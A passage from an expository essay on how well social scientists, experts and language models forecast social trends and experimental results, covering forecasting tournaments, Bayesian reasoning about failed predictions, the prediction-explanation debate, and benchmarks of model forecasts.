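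These findings are also all correlations. Teams chose their own methods and which trends to forecast, and people who build models from past data may be better forecasters for reasons other than their models.

### Did theories lose to simple models?

The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the experts* summarizes the study as showing that social scientists were overall no better than the public or simple statistics at predicting the pandemic's first year. Because the tournaments scored teams rather than theories, this result doesn't show that social science's theories lost to simple models.

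Teams were free to ignore theory. The Collaborative grouped theory-based forecasts with plain guesses, so its comparison can't distinguish between the two. The supplement describes the winning teams' methods, which show that accuracy and theory were only loosely connected. In the first tournament, the best forecast of support for Republicans came from a team with an explicit theory. It expected support to rise because earlier research had found that people become more conservative when something threatens their society. The best forecast of life satisfaction was a guess that used no information. The team that best forecast implicit anti-Asian bias doubted that the test measured anything reliable, so it predicted a constant value for the whole year.

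None of these wins proves much, because about 30 to 60 teams forecast each trend and one had to come first. But they illustrate why we can't judge a theory by the average result across teams. Two teams may derive opposite forecasts from the same theory if they assume lockdowns of different lengths. Whether a failed forecast should count against a theory depends on such assumptions, which the tournaments did not test.

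Grossmann and colleagues confirmed that the trends were unusually far from their early-2020 values between May and October 2020. The May forecasts of anti-Black bias were too high and among the least accurate. The Collaborative speculates that the movement after Floyd's death changed people's attitudes, which no theory about disease would have predicted. By November the new level was visible in the data, and the scientists beat all three baselines for both versions of this bias.

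The Collaborative accepts that social scientists might do better in normal times. It defends its choice of period on the grounds that it had picked trends covered by theories about disease and isolation, so the pandemic was a chance to test those theories when change was likely. This is reasonable, but simple rules work best when little changes, so the baselines would also be more accurate in a normal year, and it's not clear that the scientists' lead over them would grow.

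The paper also offers other possible explanations. The volunteers might have been worse forecasters than their colleagues, although many were well-established scholars. Prizes for accuracy might have made them try harder. Social scientists receive little training in forecasting, and they mostly study individuals and small groups, whose behavior may not add up simply to national trends.

In *When expert predictions fail* (2024), Grossmann, Varnum and colleagues put more of the blame on the theories. They argue that causal models in social science are too simple, mix up levels of analysis, and rarely specify how large an effect will be. For example, a forecaster whose theory is that isolation lowers life satisfaction still doesn't know whether to subtract 0.05 or 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. A team making monthly forecasts has to get that number elsewhere, most naturally from past data.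 If this diagnosis is right, the theories failed mainly because they gave hardly any predictions about these trends that were precise enough to score, rather than because they gave wrong ones.

### Could psychologists at least predict the direction?

In a companion study, *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists’ Judgments*, Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023) asked 717 scientists, about 80% of them psychologists, how US society would change after April 2020. The respondents gave percentages, but the researchers mainly scored whether they had correctly predicted a rise or a fall. This was an easier test, which any theory of how people respond to a pandemic should pass.

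For changes over six months, the scientists were right 50.5% of the time, about as often as a coin. The average hides large differences between topics:

| Topic | Scientists who predicted the direction correctly |
|---|---|
| Depression | 89% |
| Polarization | 73% |
| Trust in other people | 61% |
| Charitable giving | 59% |
| Violent crime | 54% |
| Traditionalism | 50% |
| Concern about climate change | 42% |
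| Individualism | 35% |
| Loneliness | 17% |
| Life satisfaction | 13% |

Most forecasters agreed with one another about depression, loneliness and life satisfaction, and were mostly right about the first and wrong about the others.

Hutcherson and colleagues give a confidence interval of 49% to 52% for the average, but this includes only the uncertainty from the choice of forecasters. If we also treat the ten topics as a sample of all the topics they could have asked about, the interval widens to about 32% to 66%. The study shows that psychologists did badly on several of these questions, but it doesn't establish that their forecasts are generally exactly as accurate as a coin flip.

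The starting date may explain part of the failure. The forecasters had to predict changes from April 2020, when the first shock had already arrived. Life satisfaction could therefore rise over the next six months even if the pandemic had left people less satisfied than in 2019. Someone who correctly expected harm but underestimated how quickly people would recover would have predicted the wrong direction. Both groups expected worse outcomes than followed. The scientists were right about changes over a full year just 35% of the time, though the researchers could check those changes for only five topics.

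A sample of 394 Americans did about as well as the scientists, and the data were 95 times more likely if the two groups did not differ than if they did. Psychologists who reported expertise in a topic were no more accurate about it than the others. The scientists were less confident than the public. Across both groups, more confident answers were slightly more likely to get the direction of change right, but they also exaggerated its size.

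The researchers then tested whether the future had been too chaotic to predict. In late October and early November 2020, they asked 270 scientists and 411 members of the public to estimate how much the same things had already changed since April. If surprise events had been the only problem, the scientists should have done much better in hindsight. They were right 51.9% of the time, and improved no more than the public did. But for most topics nobody had yet published the data, so the scientists had to judge the changes from news and personal experience, as the public did. The result shows that psychologists can't sense national trends without measuring them, which is a different skill from explaining trends once they have the data.

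These were also quick answers to a survey, and most respondents apparently relied on intuition, although they could have used a model. Hutcherson and colleagues wanted to study this kind of judgment because journalists often ask for it. They collected 719 statements about the pandemic by psychologists in news articles from March to May 2020. About 28% were predictions, and 27% concerned subjects outside the speaker's expertise. Nearly half came with no justification, and only 21% of the justifications referred to research. The share was similar, at 19%, in opinion pieces that psychologists wrote themselves, so it was not low just because journalists had cut the references. Yet 203 Americans surveyed by the researchers ranked psychologists among the most accurate predictors of the pandemic's effects on depression, violence and similar matters, well above economists and politicians.

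### A pandemic tournament with better scores

Public health practitioners in England did better in a much smaller contest. In *Human judgement forecasting tournaments*, 17 of them gave probabilities for pandemic-related events, and nine returned for a second round. Their median skill score, based on the Brier score, was 0.27 in the first round and 0.40 in the second, and all nine scored above zero in the second round. The best individual score was 0.88.

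The two sets of results are compatible because a score of zero marked a different baseline in each. The practitioners had to beat an imaginary rational person with no information, whereas the Collaborative's baselines had three years of data. With so few participants, it's hard to tell whether practice helped. The nine who returned improved by 0.27 on average, but three of them had done better the first time, and people's scores in the two rounds showed little correlation.

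## Does a failed forecast count against the theory behind it?

A failed forecast counts against a theory, but it counts less the more likely the forecast was to fail even if the theory is true. In the tournaments on social trends, forecasts based on a true theory could easily have lost to a simple rule, so the scientists' failures are weaker evidence against their theories than they look.

The argument against the theories has three steps:

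1. If a theory describes the real causes of an outcome, people who use it should forecast that outcome better than a rule that ignores causes.
2. Forecasters who used the theory did not beat such a rule.
3. So the theory carries little information about the outcome.

The conclusion follows if the first premise holds without exception. It doesn't, so we need probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the theory is true after a miss:

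$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{miss} \mid \text{theory true})}{P(\text{miss} \mid \text{theory false})}$$

Suppose a theory has a 50% chance of being true, and forecasters with a false theory lose to the simple rule 80% of the time. If forecasters with a true theory would lose only 20% of the time, a loss lowers that chance to 20%. If they would lose 70% of the time, a loss lowers it only to 47%. Most objections to the argument are reasons to think that forecasters with true theories often lose.

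### When the cause doesn't change

A causal theory implies how an outcome will change if something else changes. To forecast a trend, you also need to know whether that other thing will change. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives the example of wine. The barrel affects a wine's quality, so it belongs in an explanation of why a vintage turned out well. But it can't help someone predict the quality while the grapes are still on the vine.

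Suppose a theory holds that each percentage point of unemployment lowers average life satisfaction by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, and that this is exactly right. Other influences also move life satisfaction unpredictably, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points over a year. Unemployment is now 5%. A forecaster who believes the theory expects a recession to raise it to 8%, and so predicts that life satisfaction will fall by 0.3 points. The random walk predicts no change. These are the typical errors:

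| Forecast | Unemployment stays at 5% | Unemployment rises to 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Theory, expecting 8% unemployment | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Theory, given the actual unemployment rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The true theory's forecast is much less accurate than the random walk's if unemployment stays at 5%, and much more accurate if there is a recession, although even then the forecaster gets the unemployment rate wrong.

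More generally, let $\beta$ be the effect of the cause, $\Delta x$ its actual change, $\Delta \hat x$ the change the forecaster expects, and $\sigma^2$ the variance from everything else. The expected squared errors are

$$\text{theory: } \beta^2(\Delta x - \Delta \hat x)^2 + \sigma^2 \qquad \text{random walk: } \beta^2(\Delta x)^2 + \sigma^2$$

A forecast based on the theory is more accurate than a forecast of no change only if the forecaster's error in predicting the cause is smaller than the cause's actual change. If the cause doesn't change, the theory-based forecast can at best match the no-change forecast.

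One remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts. Forecasters say what they expect at several unemployment rates, and the organizers score only the answer for the rate that occurs (the last row of the table). But if unemployment stays at 5%, a conditional forecast ties with the random walk even if the theory has the size or sign of the effect wrong, so we can't use a calm year to tell a true theory from a false one. An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher changes the cause deliberately. Failed forecasts of experiments are therefore usually better evidence against a theory than failed forecasts of trends.

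This excuse is weaker for the pandemic tournaments. Isolation and the threat of disease did change a great deal in 2020, but the Forecasting Collaborative found that accounting for the course of the pandemic did not significantly improve a team's forecasts.

### Which premise failed?

A theory rarely implies a concrete prediction by itself. To get from "isolation makes people unhappy" to a number for next March, a forecaster also has to assume that lockdowns will last a certain time, that Twitter posts measure happiness, and that nothing else will offset the effect. Premises like these, which lie outside the theory but are necessary for the prediction, are auxiliary assumptions. If a theory $T$ and assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ together imply an outcome $O$, then

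$$\text{not } O \;\Rightarrow\; \text{not } (T \text{ and } A_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_n)$$

A failed forecast shows that at least one of its premises is false, but not which one. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics experiments in 1906.

The psychologist Paul Meehl thought that psychologists protected weak theories by blaming the measure, the sample or the setting whenever a prediction failed. But in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), he argued that such defenses are reasonable for a theory that has already made risky predictions that came true.

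The protection the assumptions give a theory depends on how sure people were of them beforehand. Suppose a theory has a 70% chance of being true and, together with three independent assumptions, predicts that some measure will rise. If the theory and all three assumptions are true, the measure is certain to rise. Otherwise, it is equally likely to rise or fall.

| Confidence in each assumption | Theory's probability after a correct prediction | Theory's probability after a miss |
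|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 67% |
| 80% | 78% | 53% |
| 95% | 81% | 25% |

If a forecast also rests on shaky assumptions, its success or failure is only weak evidence about the theory. Researchers who would blame those assumptions for a failure therefore can't claim much credit for a success.

Forecasters should write down their assumptions, and how sure they are of them, before the result arrives. The Forecasting Collaborative did part of this. It asked each team for its rationale and theoretical assumptions, and publicly registered the rationales with the forecasts. But it scored only the forecasts.

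The experiment on parents whose children might lose disability benefits shows how to check an assumption directly. The researchers measured the parents' beliefs and found that the video had changed them, even though it didn't increase take-up of training. The failure therefore can't be explained by saying that parents didn't believe the video. Someone could still defend the economic reasoning, perhaps by arguing that parents thought the training was useless, but they would need separate evidence for that.

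According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the philosopher Imre Lakatos described a research programme as a "hard core" of propositions that its supporters keep, surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust to fit the data. For Lakatos, a programme makes progress if each new version predicts some unexpected fact that researchers then confirm, but not if the adjustments only explain away its failures.

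An idea introduced to rescue a theory can look like an excuse and still be right. In 1930, Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle, the neutrino, carried off the energy that seemed to disappear in some radioactive decays. Some philosophers class this as an ad hoc rescue, meaning one invented just to save a theory from a particular problem. But the idea had other testable consequences, and physicists detected the neutrino in 1956.

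### Why new facts count for more than old ones

Philosophers have disagreed since the 1840s about whether new facts deserve the special weight Lakatos gave them. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later explained why prediction might seem special even if it isn't. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and Keynes thought the extra support comes entirely from that reason rather than from the timing.

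Some philosophers have gone further than Whewell and claimed that facts can't support a theory at all if someone built the theory to fit them. Colin Howson answered with an example. If you draw many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, you can propose that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share in your sample. You built this hypothesis to fit the data, but the data still support it strongly.

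A thought experiment by Patrick Maher supports the view that predicting results is better evidence for a theory than fitting results already known. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and adds that the next flip will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results before the first flip, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. We would trust the second person much more about the last flip, although both give the same 100 results and the first 99 are correct in both cases. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is about 1 in $6 \times 10^{29}$. Even if we had put the odds at a billion to one against the second person having a reliable way to predict the coin, we would now be almost certain that they had one.

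Both examples make sense if what matters is how freely someone could adjust the theory to fit the data. The urn hypothesis has one adjustable number and a large sample to determine it. The person who recited the flips could have matched any sequence, so the match proves nothing. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would class as weak predictivism, a successful prediction is valuable mainly because it shows that nobody tailored the theory to the result. *State of the field*, a review of the debate, describes a similarly mild view on which fitting known facts still gives a theory some support.

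The date of a discovery then matters less than whether the theorist used it to construct the theory. Astronomers knew about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity. On one account, Einstein did not use it to construct the theory, so it could support the theory much as a new discovery would. But such claims depend on what the theorist was thinking, which is hard to check. A forecast recorded before the result exists avoids this difficulty, because nobody could have used the result to make it.

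### Outcomes that nobody can predict well

A theory can also fail to improve forecasts because the outcome depends heavily on chance. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts imagine a "skill world", where the success of a book or song depends almost entirely on its quality, so anyone who could measure quality could predict success almost perfectly. In their "luck world", even a perfect forecaster could do no better than predict average success for everything.

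The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict people's lives with unusually good data. It drew on a study that had followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000, through interviews with parents, teachers and children and tests at home. The organizers released 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9 (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). For half of the families, they also released six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit (perseverance), eviction, material hardship, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. Participants had to predict these outcomes for the other half.

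The organizers scored valid predictions from 160 teams by $R^2$, which here is a skill score for squared error with the average of the released outcomes as the baseline. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than if the team had predicted that average for everyone.

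The organizers also fitted a simple regression with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome, or something close to it, at age 9. It did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, which reanalyzes the Challenge, some teams started from theory and earlier research and others from a large number of variables. Even so, their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth.

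By then, researchers had published more than 750 articles using these data. Salganik and colleagues accept that the field may understand children's lives less well than it thought. But they suggest that prediction may instead be a poor measure of understanding, or that the existing understanding is correct but doesn't explain why lives are so hard to predict.

In a follow-up, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f(X)$ into two parts:

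$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = \underbrace{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{E\big[(\hat f(X)-E(Y\mid X))^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

Irreducible error comes from differences between people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between the prediction and the true average for such people. More families in the data would reduce only learning error. More variables would reduce irreducible error but might increase learning error.

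Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades had been much better or worse than the best model predicted. The model predicted that one boy, Charles, would have a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but his average was 1.75. He attended an online school and had worked that term in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother stopped this. The surveys ended at age 9, too early to record any of these events.

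These stories are explanations after the fact, and plenty of teenagers with video games get good grades. The researchers reduced the risk of hindsight bias by not telling the main interviewer the child's predicted or actual grades. Still, we can't tell from the interviews how much of the error was irreducible, which greatly affects how we judge the theories. If 75% of the variance in grades was irreducible, the highest possible $R^2$ was 0.25, and the winning score of 0.19 was about three quarters of that maximum. If only 20% was irreducible, the winning score was about a quarter of the maximum. Hofman and colleagues consider estimating such limits an open problem for all but a few social systems.

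The limit also depends on the data, so better data can raise it. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports good predictions of both from essays by people born in Britain in 1958.

A low limit on how well individual outcomes can be predicted also doesn't count against a theory about averages. Suppose tutoring raises grades by 0.2 SD and half of the children receive it. Tutoring then accounts for only about 1% of the variance in grades ($0.2^2/4$), so knowing whether a child received it barely helps predict that child's grades. Yet an experiment with about 400 children per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

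### Good theories, badly applied

People can also apply a good theory badly, most easily by exaggerating the effect. A forecaster who gets the direction right but predicts more than twice the true effect will be further off than someone who predicts no effect. The Forecasting Collaborative points out that published studies often overestimate small effects, and that effects found in a laboratory may shrink outside it, where many other things also have an influence. So a forecaster could believe a true theory, take the size of the effect from published research, and still do worse than a forecast of no change.

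To tell whether a theory or the person applying it is at fault, researchers can ask several specialists to derive the forecast independently, or write the theory as a formula and let a computer apply it. If the specialists derive opposite forecasts, the theory is too vague for this kind of test, which is a fair criticism of it. If they agree and the forecast still fails, it's harder to blame their skill. Researchers could also teach the theory to a random half of a group of forecasters and compare the two halves' accuracy. If the training worked, the difference would come close to measuring how much the theory adds to accuracy.

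### Is prediction the right test?

Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) argue in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* that psychologists' focus on causes has left them with many intricate theories with little or unknown ability to predict behavior. Psychologists usually test a model on the same data they used to fit it, which makes the model look better than it is. In one example from the paper, a model with 20 weak predictors and 50 participants explains 45% of the variance in its own sample but only 2% in new data. Yarkoni and Westfall see a similar problem when researchers try several analyses and report the one that worked.

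A lack of correction makes this worse. *Putting Psychology to the Test* points out that a psychologist can misinterpret p-values for years without noticing, whereas bridges fall down when engineers get their sums wrong. Failed predictions could provide some of the missing feedback.

Hofman and colleagues distinguish the feeling that something makes sense from the ability to account for what happens. People call both understanding, but either can occur without the other. They therefore want researchers to test explanations by prediction, but they also show that the result of such a test can depend on the researcher's choices. Using one set of Twitter data and one model, they predicted how far posts would spread. Depending on the accuracy measure and the posts included, a researcher could have called the predictions extremely accurate or reported that 60% of the variance remained unexplained.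 They propose that researchers agree on common tasks, or register their predictions and accuracy measures in advance.

Shmueli treats explanation and prediction as separate aims that can require different models. A model's expected squared error on new data is the sum of the noise in the outcome, the squared bias from using the wrong model, and the variance from estimating the model with limited data:

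$$\text{expected error} = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + \text{bias}^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\hat f)$$

A researcher who wants to explain tries to eliminate bias, while one who wants to predict will accept some bias for a larger reduction in variance. Suppose $y = 0.1x + \varepsilon$, where $x$ and $\varepsilon$ both have mean 0 and variance 1, and a researcher estimates the coefficient from 50 cases. The estimate's sampling error adds about $1/50 = 0.02$ to the expected squared error, while leaving out $x$ adds only $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The model without $x$ therefore predicts better until the researcher has about 100 cases, even though $x$ is a real cause of $y$.

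The reverse mistake is to assume that the model that predicts best also gives the right explanation. Del Giudice, in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, says this mistake is widespread in scientific uses of machine learning. Models built for prediction are often deliberately biased or too complex to interpret.

Although explanation and prediction are separate aims, Shmueli expects an explanatory model to show some predictive accuracy, and recommends comparing it with the best purely predictive model. The explanatory model would rarely predict better, but the size of the gap is useful to know. If the gap is small, better theory can improve our understanding of the outcome only slightly. If it's large, researchers still have a lot to discover.

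## Can language models predict experimental results?

Language models can forecast many experiments about as well as groups of human experts, though they often misjudge how large an effect will be. A researcher can give a model the same study description that human forecasters get and receive a prediction within minutes at little cost. The model's forecast is also a harder baseline for experts to beat than "no effect" or "the same as last year". There is little reason to ask experts for forecasts if they can't beat a model that anyone can use.

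### Simulating the participants

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants in total. They predicted the effects by simulating the participants with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They described a hypothetical American to the model, added the text that one experimental group had read, and asked how this person would answer the survey question. They repeated this for a representative range of people in each condition, then compared the simulated answers across conditions. If the simulated people rate a policy at 3.2 out of 5 after a neutral text and 3.6 after an argument in its favor, the predicted effect is 0.4 points.

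Some researchers give the model a real person's earlier survey answers instead of a list of traits. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that both methods depend on how well the model approximates the population being studied.

GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues on a slightly different version of the archive, reported a correlation of 0.85. The model might have memorized some results, so the team looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted before its training data ended. The correlation for these studies was 0.90 in the working paper and remained high in the final version, so memorization can't explain most of the accuracy.

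According to the working paper, GPT-4 equaled or surpassed human forecasters, while the 2026 article says the model was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which are hard to beat. The economist Steve Bickley, who reviewed the study for a general audience, reports that combining the model's predictions with the human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

Bickley reports that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, so without correction they are probably no more accurate than a forecast of no effect. Like optimistic human forecasts, they are useful for ranking treatments, but a researcher should cut them roughly in half before using them to choose a sample size.

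The team also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the results than they had for the survey experiments, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. Experts sometimes fail to pick the best interventions in a megastudy, so matching them is less impressive than matching forecasters on the survey experiments.

### How far does this extend?

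Results from other studies are mostly encouraging but vary with the model and the type of effect. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts from two models and 119 experts for a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecasts and results was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts' average and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. In neuroscience, models scored 81.4% on a test of predicting results, while 171 neuroscientists scored 63.4%, according to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*.

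Models seem worse at predicting interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, than main effects. *The AI interviewer* cites a project that simulated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. It also cites an accuracy of about 78% in predicting the results of 276 field experiments in economics, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the most common outcome occurred.

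Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen dataset, can improve the simulations. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments. In studies outside the training data, the best version's simulated answers were 36% closer to the pattern of real answers. This figure doesn't directly measure how much better the model predicts treatment effects, since a model can get the typical answers right and still miss the difference between two groups.

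### Which of two research ideas works better?

Experiments in AI research make a good test for forecasters because researchers can run many of them quickly and score them automatically. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training. The forecaster reads a description of both ideas and predicts which one performed better on more of the source paper's benchmarks (standard performance tests).

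Their system was a version of GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and combined with a program that searches for relevant papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. To compare it with people, Wen and colleagues chose 45 pairs about language processing and recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics. The groups' majority votes were right on 48.9% of these pairs, and the system was right on 64.4%.

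That is 22 correct pairs for the experts and 29 for the system. The 95% confidence intervals are about 35% to 63% for the experts and 50% to 77% for the system, so the sample is too small to measure the system's advantage reliably. If we pick the best expert on each topic after seeing the scores, the experts' accuracy rises to 60%, though some of that gain is luck.

The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. On average, 75% of the individual votes matched the majority of their group. If five people toss coins, about 69% of the tosses match the majority, because every toss on the majority side counts as agreement. The experts may have had too little shared knowledge about these questions for averaging to help much.

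Wen and colleagues conclude that models without the extra training do no better than guessing, but their scoring rule makes this less clear. They presented each pair twice with the order reversed and counted the model as wrong if its answer changed. A model that answered at random each time would be expected to score 25%, and one that always chose the first idea would score zero. Only a model that guessed consistently, for instance by always choosing the longer description, would be expected to score 50%. GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before fine-tuning, so it may have had some ability to predict which ideas work, hidden by inconsistent answers. The experts saw each pair only once, so they faced no such penalty.

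### How much will an idea change the score?

Choosing the better of two ideas doesn't show how much better it is, so Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked for numerical predictions. They took eight old competition tasks, including predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds, and started each with a working but mediocre solution. Three models proposed 288 changes, implemented them and measured the new scores. In one case, adding a second model and averaging the two sets of predictions cut the error from 0.432 to 0.361.

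Five models then predicted the score after each edit, given the task, the current code, the idea and the edited code. To compare tasks, Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the score changes on that task. They analyzed 269 ideas, after dropping failed runs and unusable answers.

| Model | $R^2$ | Correct direction | Slope of predictions on results | Slope of results on predictions |
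|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Here $R^2$ is the squared correlation between predictions and results, so Opus 5.5's correlation is 0.70. Under a simple normal model, the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest gives on average 70% of the gain from the best idea.

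Bansal and colleagues report that all five models underestimate large changes. When an idea improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. But someone choosing an experiment has only the prediction and wants to know what result to expect. That is the slope in the last column, which follows from the other two numbers:

$$\text{slope of results on predictions} = \frac{R^2}{\text{slope of predictions on results}}$$

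All of these slopes are below 1. When Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of 1 standard deviation, the actual improvement averages about 0.8 standard deviations. The predictions were slightly too extreme, so shrinking them should make them more accurate, as in social science. Predictions can be too extreme overall and still underestimate the changes that turn out largest, because even an ideal forecaster with incomplete knowledge underestimates those changes. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an $R^2$ of 0.49 would have a slope of 0.49 in the fourth column, lower than Opus 5.5's.

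Accuracy also varied widely across tasks. Opus 5.5 had an $R^2$ of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but 0.39 for dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. With about 34 ideas per task, some of this variation is noise, but a model with a good average may still forecast poorly on a new problem. More reasoning before answering made the three strongest models more accurate, raising Opus 5.5's $R^2$ from 0.35 to 0.49. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models'.

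### Two naive baselines and a noise floor

A correlation doesn't show whether a forecaster beats a simple rule. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) made that comparison in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well models choose and interpret AI experiments. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from the benchmark's main runs, some proposed by people and others by models. The forecasting models could see the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same run.

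Jaffe and Sherburn scored the predictions by MASE, which divides each error by the average change between the run's earlier scores. They capped each value at 2 so that a few very large errors wouldn't dominate. One baseline repeated the run's last score, like the random walk in the social trends tournaments, and another repeated the best score so far.

| Forecast | MASE |
|---|---|
| Last score | 0.608 |
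| Best score so far | 0.561 |
| Halfway from the last-score baseline to the noise floor | 0.41 |
| Noise floor | 0.211 |

The noise floor is the error that would remain even if a forecaster knew each experiment's true average score. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated it by running 24 experiments nine times each with different random starting points. They report that models have closed half the gap between the last-score baseline and this floor, which implies an error of about 0.41. That error gives a skill score of about 0.27 against the stricter baseline, which uses the best score so far.

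Comparing the remaining error of 0.41 with the floor suggests that about half of it comes from randomness in the experiments, which no forecaster could remove. The true share is probably higher, because the floor doesn't include differences in how a programmer might carry out the same instructions. Extending the current trend, Jaffe and Sherburn project that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030. Models beat simple rules in this test, but Jaffe and Sherburn didn't report human forecasts of these experiments, so we can't tell from it whether models also beat experts.

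### Giving the model past results

A forecaster who has seen many similar experiments should do better than one who knows the subject only from reading. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,653 records of real experiments that used about 172,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. The records came from nine research environments, each with a fixed starting model, data, budget and way of measuring success. The paper defines a research world model as a language model that predicts what a proposed change will do in such an environment.

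They didn't retrain the model. They put past records into its prompt and asked it to predict the results of experiments it had not seen. They gave the same records to two statistical baselines. One was a nearest-neighbor rule, which looks up the most similar past experiments and uses their results. The other was ridge regression, a linear model that shrinks its coefficients to avoid fitting noise. The table shows the average rank correlations with the actual results:

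| Forecaster | Records from the same environment | Records only from other environments |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without records | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Ridge regression | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Language model with records | 0.77 | 0.73 |

(The columns cover different sets of environments, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.)

Ridge regression using records from the same environment beat the language model without records. Local data were more useful than the language model's general knowledge, much as past data helped the teams in the social trends tournaments. The statistical rules did much worse with records from other environments, because a similar change can have a different effect from a different starting point. For example, one change to the training algorithm had usually helped elsewhere, so the nearest-neighbor rule predicted a gain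 of 0.018. But the new environment already used a version of that algorithm, and the change made the score worse by 0.036. The language model without records had predicted a loss of 0.035.

Records from other environments improved the ranking more than they improved the predicted sizes. The average error in the predicted sizes fell by only about 7%, and it rose slightly in one of the five environments.

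Access to records of past results also mattered more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues tested 13 models in one environment. The models' rank correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the worst model with records beat the best one without. Increasing one model's reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest raised its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records at the lowest setting raised the correlation to 0.89. The experts who were told about a failed pilot barely changed their forecasts, but they had only one result to learn from, while these models had hundreds.

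### Has the model already seen the answer?

Researchers can usually hide a result from human forecasters by keeping the data private. But a language model's training data may include the published paper, or a summary or online discussion of it, and the model's users often can't check.

Researchers mostly deal with leakage by comparing dates. Wen and colleagues tested only pairs with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and their search program could retrieve only papers from before that date. They also tried the system on unpublished projects, which can't have leaked, and it was right 63.6% of the time. That accuracy suggests real skill but is well below the 77% on published pairs. The gap may be due to leakage, harder questions, or chance, since the unpublished set contained only 35 ideas.

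Newer models may well have been trained on the studies that were unpublished when OpenAI trained GPT-4, so repeating the test on the same archive would no longer rule out that a model remembered the results. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret for this reason.

Knowledge of the general problem is a less obvious form of leakage. Nobody had published the results of the 288 ideas in Bansal and colleagues' study, but the eight competitions are old and have public leaderboards, and a model may have learned from online discussions which methods did well in them. Using such knowledge is legitimate, since human experts rely on it too, but it may make the models look better than they would on a problem nobody has worked on.

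### Are these the questions researchers face?

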